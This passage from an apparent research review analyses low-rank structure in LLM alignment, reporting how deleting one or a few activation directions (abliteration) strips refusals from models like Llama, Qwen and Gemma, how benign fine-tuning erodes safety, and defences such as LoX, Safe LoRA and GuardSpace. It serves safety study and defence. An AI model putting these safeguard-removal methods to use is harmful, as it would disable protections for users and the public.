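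| Pan and colleagues | Input directions that predict the shift from jailbreak training | Absorbed by b | 1 in early layers, more later |
| Wollschläger and colleagues | Dimensions of a region where every direction controls refusal | Not applicable | Up to 5 |

All of these numbers could come from the same model. Alignment might add a large constant shift that has little to do with safety, a smaller shift on harmful prompts that triggers refusal, and many prompt-specific changes that affect the wording of the answer. The energy rank would then be low when the constant shift is included and high when it is removed, while a single direction would be enough to switch refusal on or off.

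Some evidence fits this picture. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, adding any of the 11 category directions produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful and harmless prompts, although the directions differ. The choice of direction mostly changed the style of refusal, with some directions leading to moral objections and others to statements that an AI has no body.

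Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tested the number of controlling directions more directly. They built subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions from 200 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, and looked for the point where adding dimensions stopped helping. For safety refusals in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one dimension was enough, and several different directions worked about equally well.

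Their Llama results also show that centring can discard the refusal direction, which is the mean of the differences between paired prompts. Averaging those differences or decomposing them without centring gave effective control, but principal component analysis, which subtracts the mean first, did not. In Qwen all three methods worked, so the mean isn't always the only usable direction.

Some kinds of refusal need more than one dimension. When Wang and colleagues instructed the models to refuse everything, even five-dimensional subspaces failed to control the behaviour reliably. Removing those subspaces had little effect in Llama and made Qwen's answers less coherent. Mistaken refusals of harmless requests may also be more complex. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that substantially more components are needed to explain 80% of the variance in their activations than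 in the activations for refusals of harmful prompts.

To reconcile the results directly, a researcher would measure everything on one pair of models, with the same prompts, layer and template. They would report the constant shift separately, find which centred directions reappear with a second set of prompts, and repeat the measurement on a matched control fine-tune. Then they would search for a refusal cone in the aligned model and calculate how much of it lies within the directions that alignment changed. A 78-dimensional subspace would contain about 1.9% of the squared length of a random direction in Llama's 4,096 dimensions. A much higher figure for the cone would link refusal to the measured shift. A figure near 1.9% would suggest that the cone consists of directions the base model already had, or that the search found ways to control refusal that alignment training never used.

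## Does a low rank make alignment easy to remove?

The worry that low-rank alignment is fragile rests on four premises:

1. **Concentration.** Alignment shifts the model's activations mostly along k directions, and k is small.
2. **Causation.** Those k directions produce the aligned behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests.
3. **Access.** Someone who wants to remove the behaviour can change the model along those directions.
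4. **No backup.** Nothing else restores the behaviour afterwards.

A low measured rank is evidence only of concentration, not of how easily alignment can be removed. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, for example, goes directly from the first to the second when it describes activations whose variance lies in a few components as "amenable to single-direction interventions".

### What concentration guarantees

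Restoring the base model's activations along the k directions that hold 95% of the energy of M undoes 95% of the shift. This part of the argument follows from the definition of the energy rank alone. Nakamura applies it only to this kind of edit, so it doesn't cover fine-tuning, jailbreaking prompts or deceptive behaviour.

The 95% is a total over all the prompts. Suppose 190 of 200 prompts shift along the same k directions and the other ten shift just as far in directions of their own. The k directions then account for 95% of the energy, but the edit leaves the shift on those ten prompts intact. The remaining 5% could also be what matters for refusal on every prompt.

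Anyone who has the base model can undo alignment at any rank, either by running the base model instead or by subtracting the whole weight update from the aligned model, which restores the base model exactly. A small k may make it possible to remove the refusals while keeping everything else the model learned in post-training. Even for that purpose, the number of directions matters less than it seems to, because 50 directions are only 1.2% of the 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B.

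### Removing the measured directions

To test causation, Nakamura deleted the strongest directions of the template-matched M from the aligned models' activations and counted refusals on 100 new harmful prompts. The control deleted the same number of random directions. Deleting the strongest directions removes more than the edit in the remark does, because it also removes whatever the base model already had along them.

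| Directions removed | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 96% | 97% | 97% |
| 1 | at most 1% | 92% | 85% | 97% |
| 3 | 0% | 54% | 80% | 94% |
| 5 | – | 24% | 92% | 93% |
| 10 | – | 6% | 66% | 96% |
| 20 | – | 1% | 10% | 87% |
| 50 | – | 1% | 3% | 95% |

The measured directions affect refusal in all three models. Removing three random directions left refusal at 99% in Gemma and 95% in Qwen. But the number of directions that must be removed varies far more between models than the energy rank of their shifts, which is between 12 and 17 in all three.

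The random control is weak because deleting three random directions out of 4,096 dimensions removes only about 0.07% of an activation's squared length on average, while deleting the strongest directions of M probably removes much more. A fairer control would delete other directions that carry as much of the activation.

Nakamura's scoring also counts gibberish and polite evasion as successful removal, because it treats an answer as a refusal only if it contains one of 15 keywords. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found that removing refusal-related components from Gemma-2-9B often turned outright refusals into deflections. In one condition, outright refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 75%, but deflections accounted for 15 of those 25 percentage points. Nakamura reports complete agreement between the keyword scores and a language-model judge, but that check covered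 150 Llama answers with zero, three or five directions removed, and none of the conditions in which refusal collapsed.

Gemma's result has independent support. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, which scored refusals with a trained classifier, removing one direction derived from safety prompts made safety refusals collapse. Other refusals, such as those of vague requests or requests beyond the model's abilities, continued at rates of roughly 30% to 50%. A functional rank of one therefore applies to a particular kind of refusal. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories suppressed refusal much more broadly.

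### Spectral order and causal order

Llama's results show how little a direction's place in the spectrum reveals about its effect. Nakamura removed each of the five strongest directions separately, starting from a refusal rate of 97%:

- Removing the strongest direction lowered refusal to 84%.
- Removing the second-strongest left it at 99%.
- Removing the third, fourth or fifth left it at 94%, which is within chance of 97% on 100 prompts.

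The effects aren't additive either. Adding the separate changes predicts a refusal rate of about 77% with all five directions removed, but the measured rate was 92%. Refusal was also higher with five directions removed than with three, by 12 prompts out of 100. Chance alone would rarely produce an increase that large in a single comparison.

A direction's effect on behaviour depends on how far alignment moves the activations along it and how strongly later layers respond to that movement. The singular value measures only the movement. Suppose alignment shifts activations by 10 along one direction and by 1 along another, and the later layers are a hundred times more sensitive to the second. The second direction then has ten times the effect on behaviour, even though the first holds 99% of the energy.

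*Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) gives an extreme example from GPT-2, whose activations have 768 dimensions. Eight directions held about 95% of the variance in its middle layers. Keeping only those eight raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 47 to 3,441. Keeping 256 directions preserved about 99.9% of the variance, but perplexity was still 145.

Ranking directions by variance may work especially badly for refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that the refusal direction of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct lies in the lowest tenth by activation variance. Reblitz-Richardson also removed one refusal direction from each of four models and measured the participation ratio of the activations just before the answer begins.

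| Model | Participation ratio | Effect of removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6 | Refusal fell from 100% to 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.2 | Refusal fell from 90% to 47.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.8 | 4% of refusals changed |
| OLMo-3-7B | 14.7 | Refusal fell from 57.5% to 0% |

Removal worked completely on the models with the lowest and highest participation ratios and worst on one in between. These ratios measure the dimensionality of the activations, not of the alignment shift, and four models are too few to establish a trend.

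Nakamura needed about ten directions for Qwen, but Reblitz-Richardson found that removing just the refusal direction was enough. Nakamura took the singular directions in order of strength, so that count is an upper bound on the functional rank.

If the refusal direction is an equal mixture of the ten strongest singular directions, its cosine with each of them is only 0.32. Removing each singular direction takes away a tenth of the refusal direction's squared length, so a researcher has to remove all ten to match the effect of removing the refusal direction itself. In Nakamura's measurements, the strongest direction of Qwen's template-matched M had an average cosine of only 0.18 with the refusal direction.

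Functional rank also depends on the method of intervention. When Reblitz-Richardson removed a direction from OLMo-3 by editing the weights, refusal disappeared. Removing the same direction from the activations at one layer reversed 50 of 100 decisions. Of those, 33 changed from compliance to refusal and 17 changed the other way, so total refusals rose. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Wang and colleagues found that one dimension was enough to control safety refusals, but removing one direction in Reblitz-Richardson's experiment only halved them.

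### Does a higher rank protect?

A high-rank weight update doesn't guarantee that alignment is hard to remove. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Altaf found that 78% of the weight update's directions were above rounding error. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) removed a single activation direction from the same model, and its refusal rate fell from 93.8% to 13.6%.

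The activation shift could be different, and Nakamura tested this in the small network described earlier. The network has an ordinary yes-or-no task and a safety rule that requires the answer "no" in one corner of the input space. Nakamura varied the strength of the training term that raises the rank, then deleted the strongest directions of the shift. Compliance is the share of inputs in that corner for which the network answers "no".

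| Strength of the rank term | 95% energy rank | Compliance, none removed | 40 removed | 80 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 96% | 26% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 42 | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 51 | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 52 | 78% | 100% | 68% |
| 50 | 52 | 71% | 10% | 14% |

The energy rank is about 40% of the maximum at strengths of both 5 and 50, but one network keeps its safe behaviour and the other loses it. Nakamura concludes that the rank can help diagnose the structure of a shift but shouldn't be a training target.

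The "robust" networks may not be robust. Deleting 80 of the 128 directions raised compliance from 86% to 100%, which is odd if the deletion was damaging a learned rule. The safe answer is always "no", so a network that has lost most of its information and answers "no" to everything would score 100%. The results table gives only compliance, but accuracy on the ordinary task after each deletion would show whether this happened. Either way, two networks with the same energy rank responded in opposite ways to the same deletion.

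### Why identical refusals give a low stable rank

The wording of refusals provides a more direct case for protection. Refusals in safety datasets often begin with the same phrases, such as "I'm sorry". Labunets (2026) argues in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* that this repetition concentrates the training signal, and with it the model's refusal activations, in very few directions.

Suppose we have N harmful prompts, each with a target refusal. Let E be a matrix with one row per prompt and one column per token in the vocabulary. Each row has a 1 in the column for the first token of that prompt's target refusal and zeros elsewhere.

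Every row contains a single 1, so the energy of E is N. Two different columns never have a 1 in the same row, so the columns are at right angles. Each singular value is therefore just the length of a column, √c for a token that opens c of the refusals. Dividing the energy by the square of the largest singular value gives

$$\text{stable rank of } E = \frac{N}{\max c} = \frac{1}{\max f}$$

where f = c/N is a token's frequency. If every refusal opens with the same token, the stable rank is 1. If 15 openings are equally common, it is 15. The most common opening determines the result, so variety among the rest doesn't help. With 60 refusals, of which 45 begin with "I" and 15 begin with tokens used only once, there are 16 distinct openings but the stable rank is only 1.33.

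The training signal depends on the model's predictions as well. For the usual loss on the first token, the gradient with respect to the last layer's activations is

$$G = (P - E)\,W^{\top}$$

Here P holds the probability the model gives each token, and W holds the vector the model uses to score each token. A training step on one prompt pushes the activation towards the target token's vector and away from the average of all the token vectors, weighted by the probabilities in P. If every prompt has the same target token, training pushes all their activations towards the same vector.

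P can cancel most of the benefit of variety. Suppose the model already expects "I" with near certainty on every prompt, and the targets are m other tokens in equal numbers. Every row of P − E then has a 1 in the column for "I" and a −1 somewhere else. The energy is 2N and the largest squared singular value is N + N/m, so

$$\text{stable rank of } P - E = \frac{2m}{m+1}$$

The stable rank is 1.6 for four openings and 1.9 for sixteen, and it never reaches 2, because the targets all share the push away from "I" however varied they are. Labunets saw a similar levelling-off in OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, using 80 prompts that it normally refuses with a reply beginning with "I". The stable rank of the last layer's gradient rose a little with more openings and then stopped rising, while in a middle layer it was about 2.3 times as high.

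The lemma about E can't by itself predict what happens in earlier layers. Labunets proves that multiplying by a shared invertible matrix changes the stable rank by a factor of at most the square of that matrix's condition number (its largest singular value divided by its smallest). A condition number of 10 therefore allows a hundredfold change in either direction. Real layers also act differently on different prompts, so researchers have to measure the link between openings and activations.

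### How low is a stable rank of 1 to 3?

Labunets took the activations of OLMo 2 1B on harmful prompts and subtracted its average activation on harmless ones. The resulting matrix, which doesn't involve a base model, had a stable rank of roughly 1 to 3, with 60 prompts and 2,048 dimensions. The activation changes from small training steps on refusals also had a stable rank of roughly 1 to 3.

Labunets compares these values with 60, the largest possible. The noise baseline for a matrix of this shape, about 44, is a better comparison. The measured values are still about 15 to 44 times lower than this baseline, but much of the gap comes from the mean, because Labunets didn't centre the matrices for this measurement. The strongest direction of the training-step changes had an average cosine of 0.96 with their mean.

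If a constant shift holds half the energy and the rest is structureless noise, the stable rank is just under 2, and it rises to about 43 after centring. A stable rank between 1 and 3 shows that harmful prompts move the activations in a common direction, but it gives very little information about how many other directions refusal uses.

The uncentred measure is still relevant to single-direction removal. The average row of this matrix is the refusal direction before scaling to unit length. The stable rank is one divided by the strongest direction's share of the energy. At a stable rank of 1.5, one direction accounts for two thirds of the difference between harmful and harmless activations. At a stable rank of 3, it accounts for one third, so removing it leaves the other two thirds.

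### Varying how a model refuses

Labunets tested the connection between rank and ease of removal in two ways. One experiment kept the model fixed and varied the training data, using nine sets of 80 harmful prompts. The refusals in each set began with between one and 16 different first tokens. Sets with more first tokens had a higher stable rank, and removing one direction reduced refusals slightly less.

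This can't show that the openings caused the difference, because every set used the same trained model. The sets contained different prompts, and prompts that draw more varied refusals may also cover more varied subjects. The openings of the model's own answers were also far less varied than those in the dataset.

The other experiment comes closer to a matched control. Labunets fine-tuned the model to refuse 40 ordinary chemistry questions, and kept the questions the same while varying the number of different openings from one to 16. To compare models that refused about equally often, Labunets stopped at the first checkpoint with a refusal rate of at least 60%. More openings gave a higher stable rank and a smaller drop in refusals after removal.

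The variety of openings has a moderate effect. Over the course of training, removing one direction lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points with eight openings and 37.5 points with 16, a difference of seven questions out of 40. In both cases the drop became smaller with further training on the same data, so it also depends on the amount of training.

The study is also limited to one model with a billion parameters and small sets of English prompts. Labunets estimated each refusal direction from the same prompts used to test its removal. This favours the attacker and doesn't show whether the direction would work on new prompts.

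Labunets also didn't test removing several directions. A stable rank of 3 could mean that three equally strong directions hold all the energy, in which case someone could remove all three. It could also mean that one direction holds a third of the energy and hundreds of weak ones hold the rest, and these might be much harder to remove without damaging the model. Labunets doesn't consider varied refusals a complete defence.

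Abu Shairah and colleagues changed the refusals more drastically, by fine-tuning three chat models on answers that contain a neutral overview of the topic, then a refusal, then the reasons for it. After they removed the most effective single direction from each model, the fine-tuned models still refused 91% to 97% of harmful requests, compared with 14% to 21% for the original models.

The edited models also lost more of their general ability. The longer-refusal version of Llama-2-7B fell from 46.4% to 41.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while the original fell only from 47.5% to 46.8%. This suggests that the removed direction affected more than refusal.

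Abu Shairah and colleagues attribute the protection to a safety signal spread over many dimensions, but they never measured a rank. The new format also moves the refusal several sentences into the answer, so a direction computed before the answer starts might not capture the decision to refuse. They also compared their models with the original models, which had no extra refusal training. Fine-tuning on the same requests with short refusals would show how much of the protection comes from the longer format and how much from the extra training.

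### Can something else restore refusal?

The rest of the model may compensate for a removed direction. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which later parts of a network partly made up for a deleted component. One of those studies attributes some of this effect to normalisation, which rescales activations at each layer, so compensation doesn't require a component that serves as a backup. Similar compensation might explain Llama's rebound at five directions, but nobody has tested that.

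Models that write out their reasoning before answering may have another backup. Yang, Meier and colleagues (*Beyond a Single Direction*, 2026) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. They pushed the model's activations away from refusal and varied what happened to its written reasoning.

| Activations | Written reasoning | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
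| Unchanged | Original | 0% |
| Pushed away from refusal | Original | 39% |
| Pushed away from refusal | None | 70% |
| Pushed away from refusal | Rewritten during the push | 94% |
| Unchanged | Rewritten during an earlier push | 48% |

The original reasoning partly restored refusal, since the model answered far fewer requests with it than without it. In ordinary use, though, a model writes its reasoning after the intervention has begun, and that reasoning made removal more effective. The last row shows that the altered text alone produced about half of the effect, even with the activations back to normal.

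Yang and colleagues checked their scoring on 50 hand-labelled answers. Searching for standard refusal phrases found only 36% of the real refusals, so they used a safety classifier, which found 84%. Their experiments cover one model, and they pushed activations along a direction instead of deleting that direction, so the percentages aren't directly comparable with Nakamura's.

Removing a single direction worked less well on GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open reasoning model. Reblitz-Richardson tried three ways of estimating the model's refusal direction. One changed 4% of refusals, another changed none, and the third seemed to remove 88%, but by making the text incoherent. A keyword search would have counted that text as successful removal.

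### Who is exposed, and to what?

A low functional rank is good evidence that alignment is easy to remove, because measuring it means removing the behaviour. If deleting one direction stops a model from refusing, anyone who can edit its weights or activations can delete it too, including anyone who downloads an open model or steals a closed one. Someone who can only send prompts to a hosted model cannot make that edit, whatever the rank.

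A low spectral rank doesn't support the same conclusion, because it doesn't show whether the strong directions cause the behaviour. Llama's second-strongest direction, for example, had almost no effect. A high spectral rank doesn't show that alignment is hard to remove either, since a single direction that is weak in the spectrum may still control refusal.

The damage from removing refusal also varies between models. Reblitz-Richardson found that deleting the refusal direction barely changed OLMo-3's accuracy on moral judgments but reduced Llama's from 75% to 60%. Random deletions of the same size left Llama's accuracy at about 75%. OLMo's refusals depend mainly on a narrow signal of harm, whereas Llama's draw on a broader range of moral content. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that this breadth makes refusal harder to remove without other damage, but the models differ in many other ways, so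 the evidence is only correlational.

None of these ranks establishes whether a model will resist persuasion. GPT-OSS withstood single-direction removal, but when Reblitz-Richardson placed an argument for answering in its reasoning, it answered six of ten requests it had always refused, and five of ten in a repeat. The sample is tiny, but it shows that a model can resist one kind of attack without resisting another.

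*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) compared attacks more systematically, including some that use prompts and others that change the model itself, although it studied the recovery of hazardous biological knowledge rather than refusal. Across 65 models and 11 attacks, three principal components explained 89% of the variation in success. Similar attacks tended to succeed on the same models, so testing a model against one attack helps predict how well similar attacks will work but is a poor substitute for testing it against different ones.

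How easily retraining can remove a behaviour also has to be tested separately. An update that undoes a behaviour can have a lower rank than the update that taught it, because it only has to change the behaviour, not reverse every change in the weights.

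## Can low-rank structure help preserve alignment in later training?

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. Zhou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to sort news articles by topic, and it then refused only 4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, trained two small chat models on 100 school mathematics problems and had another model rate their answers to harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. Qwen3-1.7B's rating rose from 1.24 to 3.42, while Llama-3.2-3B's rose only from 1.11 to 1.38.

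If the preservation hypothesis is right, a developer could prevent later training from weakening alignment by strengthening the few directions alignment depends on before releasing the model. The developer could also restrict what later training can change, but only if they control that training.

### Strengthening six directions

In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) strengthened the main directions of the alignment update. They aligned Llama-2-7B with DPO on 65,600 examples and computed the update ΔW for every weight matrix. To decide how many directions mattered, they added only the k strongest directions of each update to the base model, and raised k until harmful answers were about as rare as in the fully aligned model. Six directions per matrix were enough for this model, and three for the others they tested. This k is a functional rank, but the test counts only harmful answers,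 so a model that produced gibberish would also pass.

LoX then adds an extra helping of those directions to the aligned model, with no further training:

$$W_{\text{LoX}} = W_{\text{base}} + \Delta W + \alpha\,\text{Proj}_k(\Delta W)$$

Proj_k keeps the part of ΔW that lies in its k strongest output directions. With α = 1.25, the six directions become 2.25 times as strong and the rest of the update stays the same.

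Perin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models with and without LoX on five datasets. The table shows the share of 100 AdvBench requests for which a judge model gave the answer the worst possible safety score.

| Later training data | Without LoX | With LoX |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 11% | 0% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 52% | 7% |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 32% | 9% |
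| 100 harmful examples | 63% | 9% |
| 10 examples that teach total obedience | 84% | 42% |

The protected model still learned the new task, reaching 36.5% accuracy on GSM8K compared with 37.1% without LoX.

The last row averages three runs that gave 12%, 38% and 77%, so it's a rough estimate. On a model aligned with a third as much data, LoX raised the obedience attack's success rate from 69% to 81%. Longer training and higher learning rates also weakened the protection. When Perin and colleagues picked the most helpful Dolly model from several such runs, the rate of harmful answers was 60% without LoX and 33% with it.

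The six directions hold little of the alignment update's energy. The update's ten strongest directions make up 38.7% of its size on average, or about 15% of its energy, and reaching 90% takes almost 2,000 directions. The functional rank is therefore hundreds of times smaller than the energy rank. Fifteen percent is still far above noise, since the ten strongest directions of a random 4,096-by-4,096 matrix hold about 1%.

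### Does later training attack those directions?

Perin and colleagues argue that later fine-tuning counteracts the strongest directions of the alignment update. As evidence, they add the later update to the alignment update and measure how much of the total lies in the alignment update's top k directions. For k = 10, GSM8K training lowered this share from 0.387 to 0.218 (as a fraction of size, not energy). Models whose share fell less also stayed safer.

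But the share would fall even if later training left those directions alone, because any new update makes the total larger. Suppose the later update is s times as large as the alignment update and points in random directions relative to it. In a matrix with m output dimensions, the new share R′ is related to the old share R by

$$R'^2 \approx \frac{R^2 + s^2 k/m}{1+s^2}$$

Setting s to 1.5 reproduces the measured value for k = 10. With the same s and m = 4,096, the formula also predicts the values for larger k.

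| k | Alignment update alone | Predicted after GSM8K | Measured after GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.22 (fitted) | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| 500 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 2,000 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The measurements look like dilution and show no sign that later training targets the alignment directions. The model aligned on the least data fits the same formula with s of about 2.4, presumably because its alignment update was smaller. The link between the retained share and safety could then mean only that a larger alignment update is better preserved. Refusal can still fail under dilution, because the later update can push the model towards compliance along other directions.

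Perin and colleagues offer a second explanation that fits dilution better. They mapped the rate of harmful answers around the aligned model in weight space and found that the model sits in a narrow safe region, close to an unsafe one. LoX moves the model to a wider safe region, so the same later training no longer pushes it into the unsafe one.

If distance from the boundary is what matters, strengthening the whole update might work too. Perin and colleagues got the best results with the low-rank version when they compared the two at equal α, where the whole update moves the weights more than 2.5 times as far. For the obedience attack, the closest match in distance is between the whole update at α = 0.5, which gave 51% harmful answers, and six directions at α = 1.25, which gave 42%. That gap is well within the spread between runs. But the Alpaca results favour the top directions, because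 six of them beat the whole update at every α despite moving the weights less.

Strengthening makes the model's responses worse even before any later training. A judge model's helpfulness rating fell from 2.08 to 1.79 on a five-point scale, and some refusals shrank to only "No" or "None". At α = 1.5 the text became incoherent.

### Filtering the update

Other defences limit or correct the later update. **Safe LoRA** filters it after training. According to *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025), the method compares each fine-tuning update with the alignment update and, if the two differ too much, projects the fine-tuning update onto the alignment update.

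Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, tested Safe LoRA on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using GSM8K data with 10% harmful examples mixed in. The model gave unsafe answers to 56% of new malicious prompts after ordinary LoRA and 36% after Safe LoRA, with almost the same accuracy. On clean GSM8K data, the two methods had identical safety and accuracy scores, as if the projection had never taken effect.

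**GuardSpace**, Zhang and colleagues' own method, constrains the update throughout training. They run harmful prompts through the aligned model and collect the inputs to each layer as the columns of a matrix X. A direction is in the null space if none of these inputs has any component along it. Let P be the projection onto the null space. GuardSpace trains the LoRA matrices B and A in the form

$$W' + BAP$$

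Since PX = 0, the trained part doesn't change the layer's output on the collected inputs, whatever values B and A take. If every trained layer has such a projection, the first layer's output on these prompts stays the same, so the second layer's input does too, and so on up to the model's first predicted token.

On the same contaminated GSM8K data, GuardSpace reduced unsafe answers from 56% to 3.6% and reached 28.0% accuracy, compared with 23.8% for ordinary LoRA. It also initializes LoRA from the parts of the pretrained weights that respond least to harmful prompts, but this matters much less than the projection. Removing this initialization raised unsafe answers to 5.2%, while removing the projection raised them to 52%.

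The exact guarantee is hard to keep in practice. Five hundred prompts of ten tokens each give 5,000 input vectors, more than the 4,096 dimensions of a typical layer in this model, so there may be no direction orthogonal to all of them. An implementation then has to treat small components as zero, which makes the guarantee only approximate. The projection also has to generalise to prompts outside the sample. With 120 prompts, the rate of unsafe answers was 24.8%, and it levelled off at 4% to 6% once the sample exceeded about 220.

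GuardSpace depends on harmful prompts leaving enough of the input space free for the new task. The alignment update doesn't have to be low-rank.

**LSSF**, from Zhou and colleagues, repairs a model's safety after fine-tuning. They train the aligned model on 500 harmful answers and reverse the weight change to get a "safety vector". They then find the directions in which each layer's outputs vary most on 128 harmful requests paired with refusals, keep the part of the safety vector in those directions, and add it to the fine-tuned model. In the news-sorting model, this raised refusals on AdvBench from 4% to 100% and lowered accuracy from 86% to 85%.

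RESTA, an earlier method, adds the whole safety vector. With the same model, it gave 51% refusals and 69% accuracy, so the projection seems useful there. With Qwen2.5-7B, though, RESTA did about as well as LSSF, with 99% refusals and no loss of accuracy.

### Are the protected directions specific to safety?

A filter on the alignment directions will impair learning of a new task if the task requires those directions. Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether this happens on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They took the k strongest output directions of each model's alignment update, then fine-tuned the aligned model on 20,000 mathematics problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful answers. They kept only the part of each new update within those k directions and measured how much of the new behaviour remained.

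Two controls used random directions instead. One used k directions chosen at random from all those in the alignment update, regardless of strength, and the other used k directions from a random matrix.

The remaining energy grew in proportion to k and was about the same for the top directions as for random directions. A quarter of the directions held about a quarter of the energy of either update. Harmful training therefore doesn't concentrate in alignment's top directions, which is consistent with the dilution interpretation of the LoX measurements.

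The effects on behaviour did differ. The next table rescales the published scores for k equal to a quarter of the directions, so that 0% is the aligned model's score and 100% is the score with the complete new update.

| Model | Harmful learning, top directions | Harmful learning, random | Mathematics, top directions | Mathematics, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 39% | 20–24% | 35% | 13–17% |
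| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 46% | 19–20% | 43% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35% | 4–12% | 27% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32% | 12–17% | 0% | 14% |
| Llama-2 7B | 36% | 10% | 40% | 30% |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the top directions amplify useful and harmful learning alike, so they reflect general learning rather than safety. The results for the two smallest models fit this conclusion well. In the three larger models, the top directions at least roughly double harmful learning but have little or no effect on mathematics. Treating this difference as evidence for a safety subspace would be risky, because the whole mathematics gain in those models is only 7 to 11 percentage points. The published accuracies are rounded to whole points, and one point is 9% to 14% of that gain.

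The removal experiment is closer to what a defence would do. Ponkshe and colleagues trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, then deleted the part of the update that lay in alignment's top k directions. Harmfulness and mathematics accuracy both fell as k grew. Deleting the top directions reduced harmfulness at a similar rate to deleting random ones but lowered accuracy more, so alignment's directions were a worse choice than random directions for reducing harm while preserving accuracy.

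In tests on two of the Qwen models, general knowledge stayed about the same and the models didn't start refusing harmless prompts, so broad damage doesn't explain the result. Ponkshe and colleagues repeated the experiments on a model they had aligned themselves, using DPO, and found the same pattern.

Ponkshe and colleagues also looked for a safety subspace by comparing the dominant directions of the alignment, harmful and mathematics updates. If safety had its own directions, the alignment and harmful updates should share them, because they change safety in opposite ways. But that pair never had the largest overlap. The mathematics and harmful updates overlapped most, though this comparison isn't entirely fair because those two runs shared a starting point and training settings, while the companies' alignment training differed from them in both. The update from the researchers' own safety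 tuning, which provides a better comparison, overlapped most with the mathematics update.

This is consistent with the finding that removing one activation direction can stop refusals. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that such directions control behaviour in a particular model, but they dispute the stronger assumption that safety has a stable set of directions which a developer can protect without affecting anything else.

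### Strengthening does not require specificity

LoX and these negative results can both be right. Suppose a model refuses as long as some refusal score stays above zero. The alignment directions contribute 1 to the score, and later training lowers it by 1.2 through changes in any directions. The score ends at −0.2, so the model no longer refuses. If LoX raises the contribution to 2.25, the score ends at 1.05 and the model still refuses.

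In this example, the method would still work even if the alignment directions were just as important for mathematics. A filter, however, needs directions that are specific to safety, because it blocks changes along them regardless of their purpose. Strengthening shared directions should still have side effects, which is consistent with the drop in helpfulness under LoX.

The two studies also used different numbers of directions. Ponkshe and colleagues tested sets of at least 1% of the directions, or about 40 per matrix in Llama-2 7B, while LoX used six. When they kept only the top 40 directions of the harmful update, 4% of its effect on harmfulness remained. This suggests that freezing LoX's six directions would do little to stop harmful training, even though strengthening them helps.

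The argument largely doesn't apply to GuardSpace, because GuardSpace restricts the inputs that an update responds to, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues restricted the output directions that it can write to. Updates for two tasks can write to the same output directions even when the tasks have distinguishable inputs. However, the inputs may also overlap. In Ponkshe and colleagues' activation tests, mathematics problems and harmful prompts shared more of their dominant directions than expected by chance, and in some cases more than two sets of harmful prompts shared with each other.

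### The curvature account

If later updates lie mostly outside the alignment directions, why does harmless training damage refusal? Springer and colleagues propose an explanation based on curvature. Their theory concerns sensitivity, meaning how much a small change in the weights alters the model's answers on alignment data.

The Fisher information matrix F measures this. It is the average of the outer product of the gradient of log π(y|x) with itself, where π is the model's probability for answer y to prompt x. Springer and colleagues assume that the aligned model already gives the ideal distribution of answers. For a small weight change Δθ, the loss of alignment is then approximately

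$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\, \Delta\theta$$

Eigenvectors of F with large eigenvalues are sensitive directions, where a change has a large effect, while a change along an eigenvector with an eigenvalue near zero does almost nothing. Shiromani's leverage uses the same kind of quantity, measured on general text instead of alignment data.

The theory applies under three conditions:

1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** A few eigenvalues of F are large and the rest are close to zero.
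2. **Initial orthogonality.** The first fine-tuning step has almost no component in the sensitive directions.
3. **Curvature coupling.** The fine-tuning loss curves in a way that turns later steps towards the sensitive directions.

A two-weight example shows how the third condition works. Let x be a weight that alignment doesn't depend on and y a sensitive one, and suppose fine-tuning minimises

$$L(x,y) = -x - 0.1\,xy$$

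starting from x = y = 0. The gradient there is (−1, 0), so training begins by increasing x and leaves y alone. Once x is positive, though, increasing y lowers the loss too. After a training time t, x is about t and y is about 0.05t². If the eigenvalue of F along y is 100, the alignment loss is ½ · 100 · y², which is 0.125 at t = 1 and 2 at t = 2. Doubling the training time multiplied the damage by 16.

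In general, Springer and colleagues expand the path of training as

$$\theta(t) - \theta(0) = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,Hg + O(t^3)$$

where g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss and H its matrix of second derivatives. If g has no sensitive component but Hg does, the movement in sensitive directions grows with t² and the alignment loss with t⁴. They call this a quartic law and use it to explain why safety can seem to collapse suddenly.

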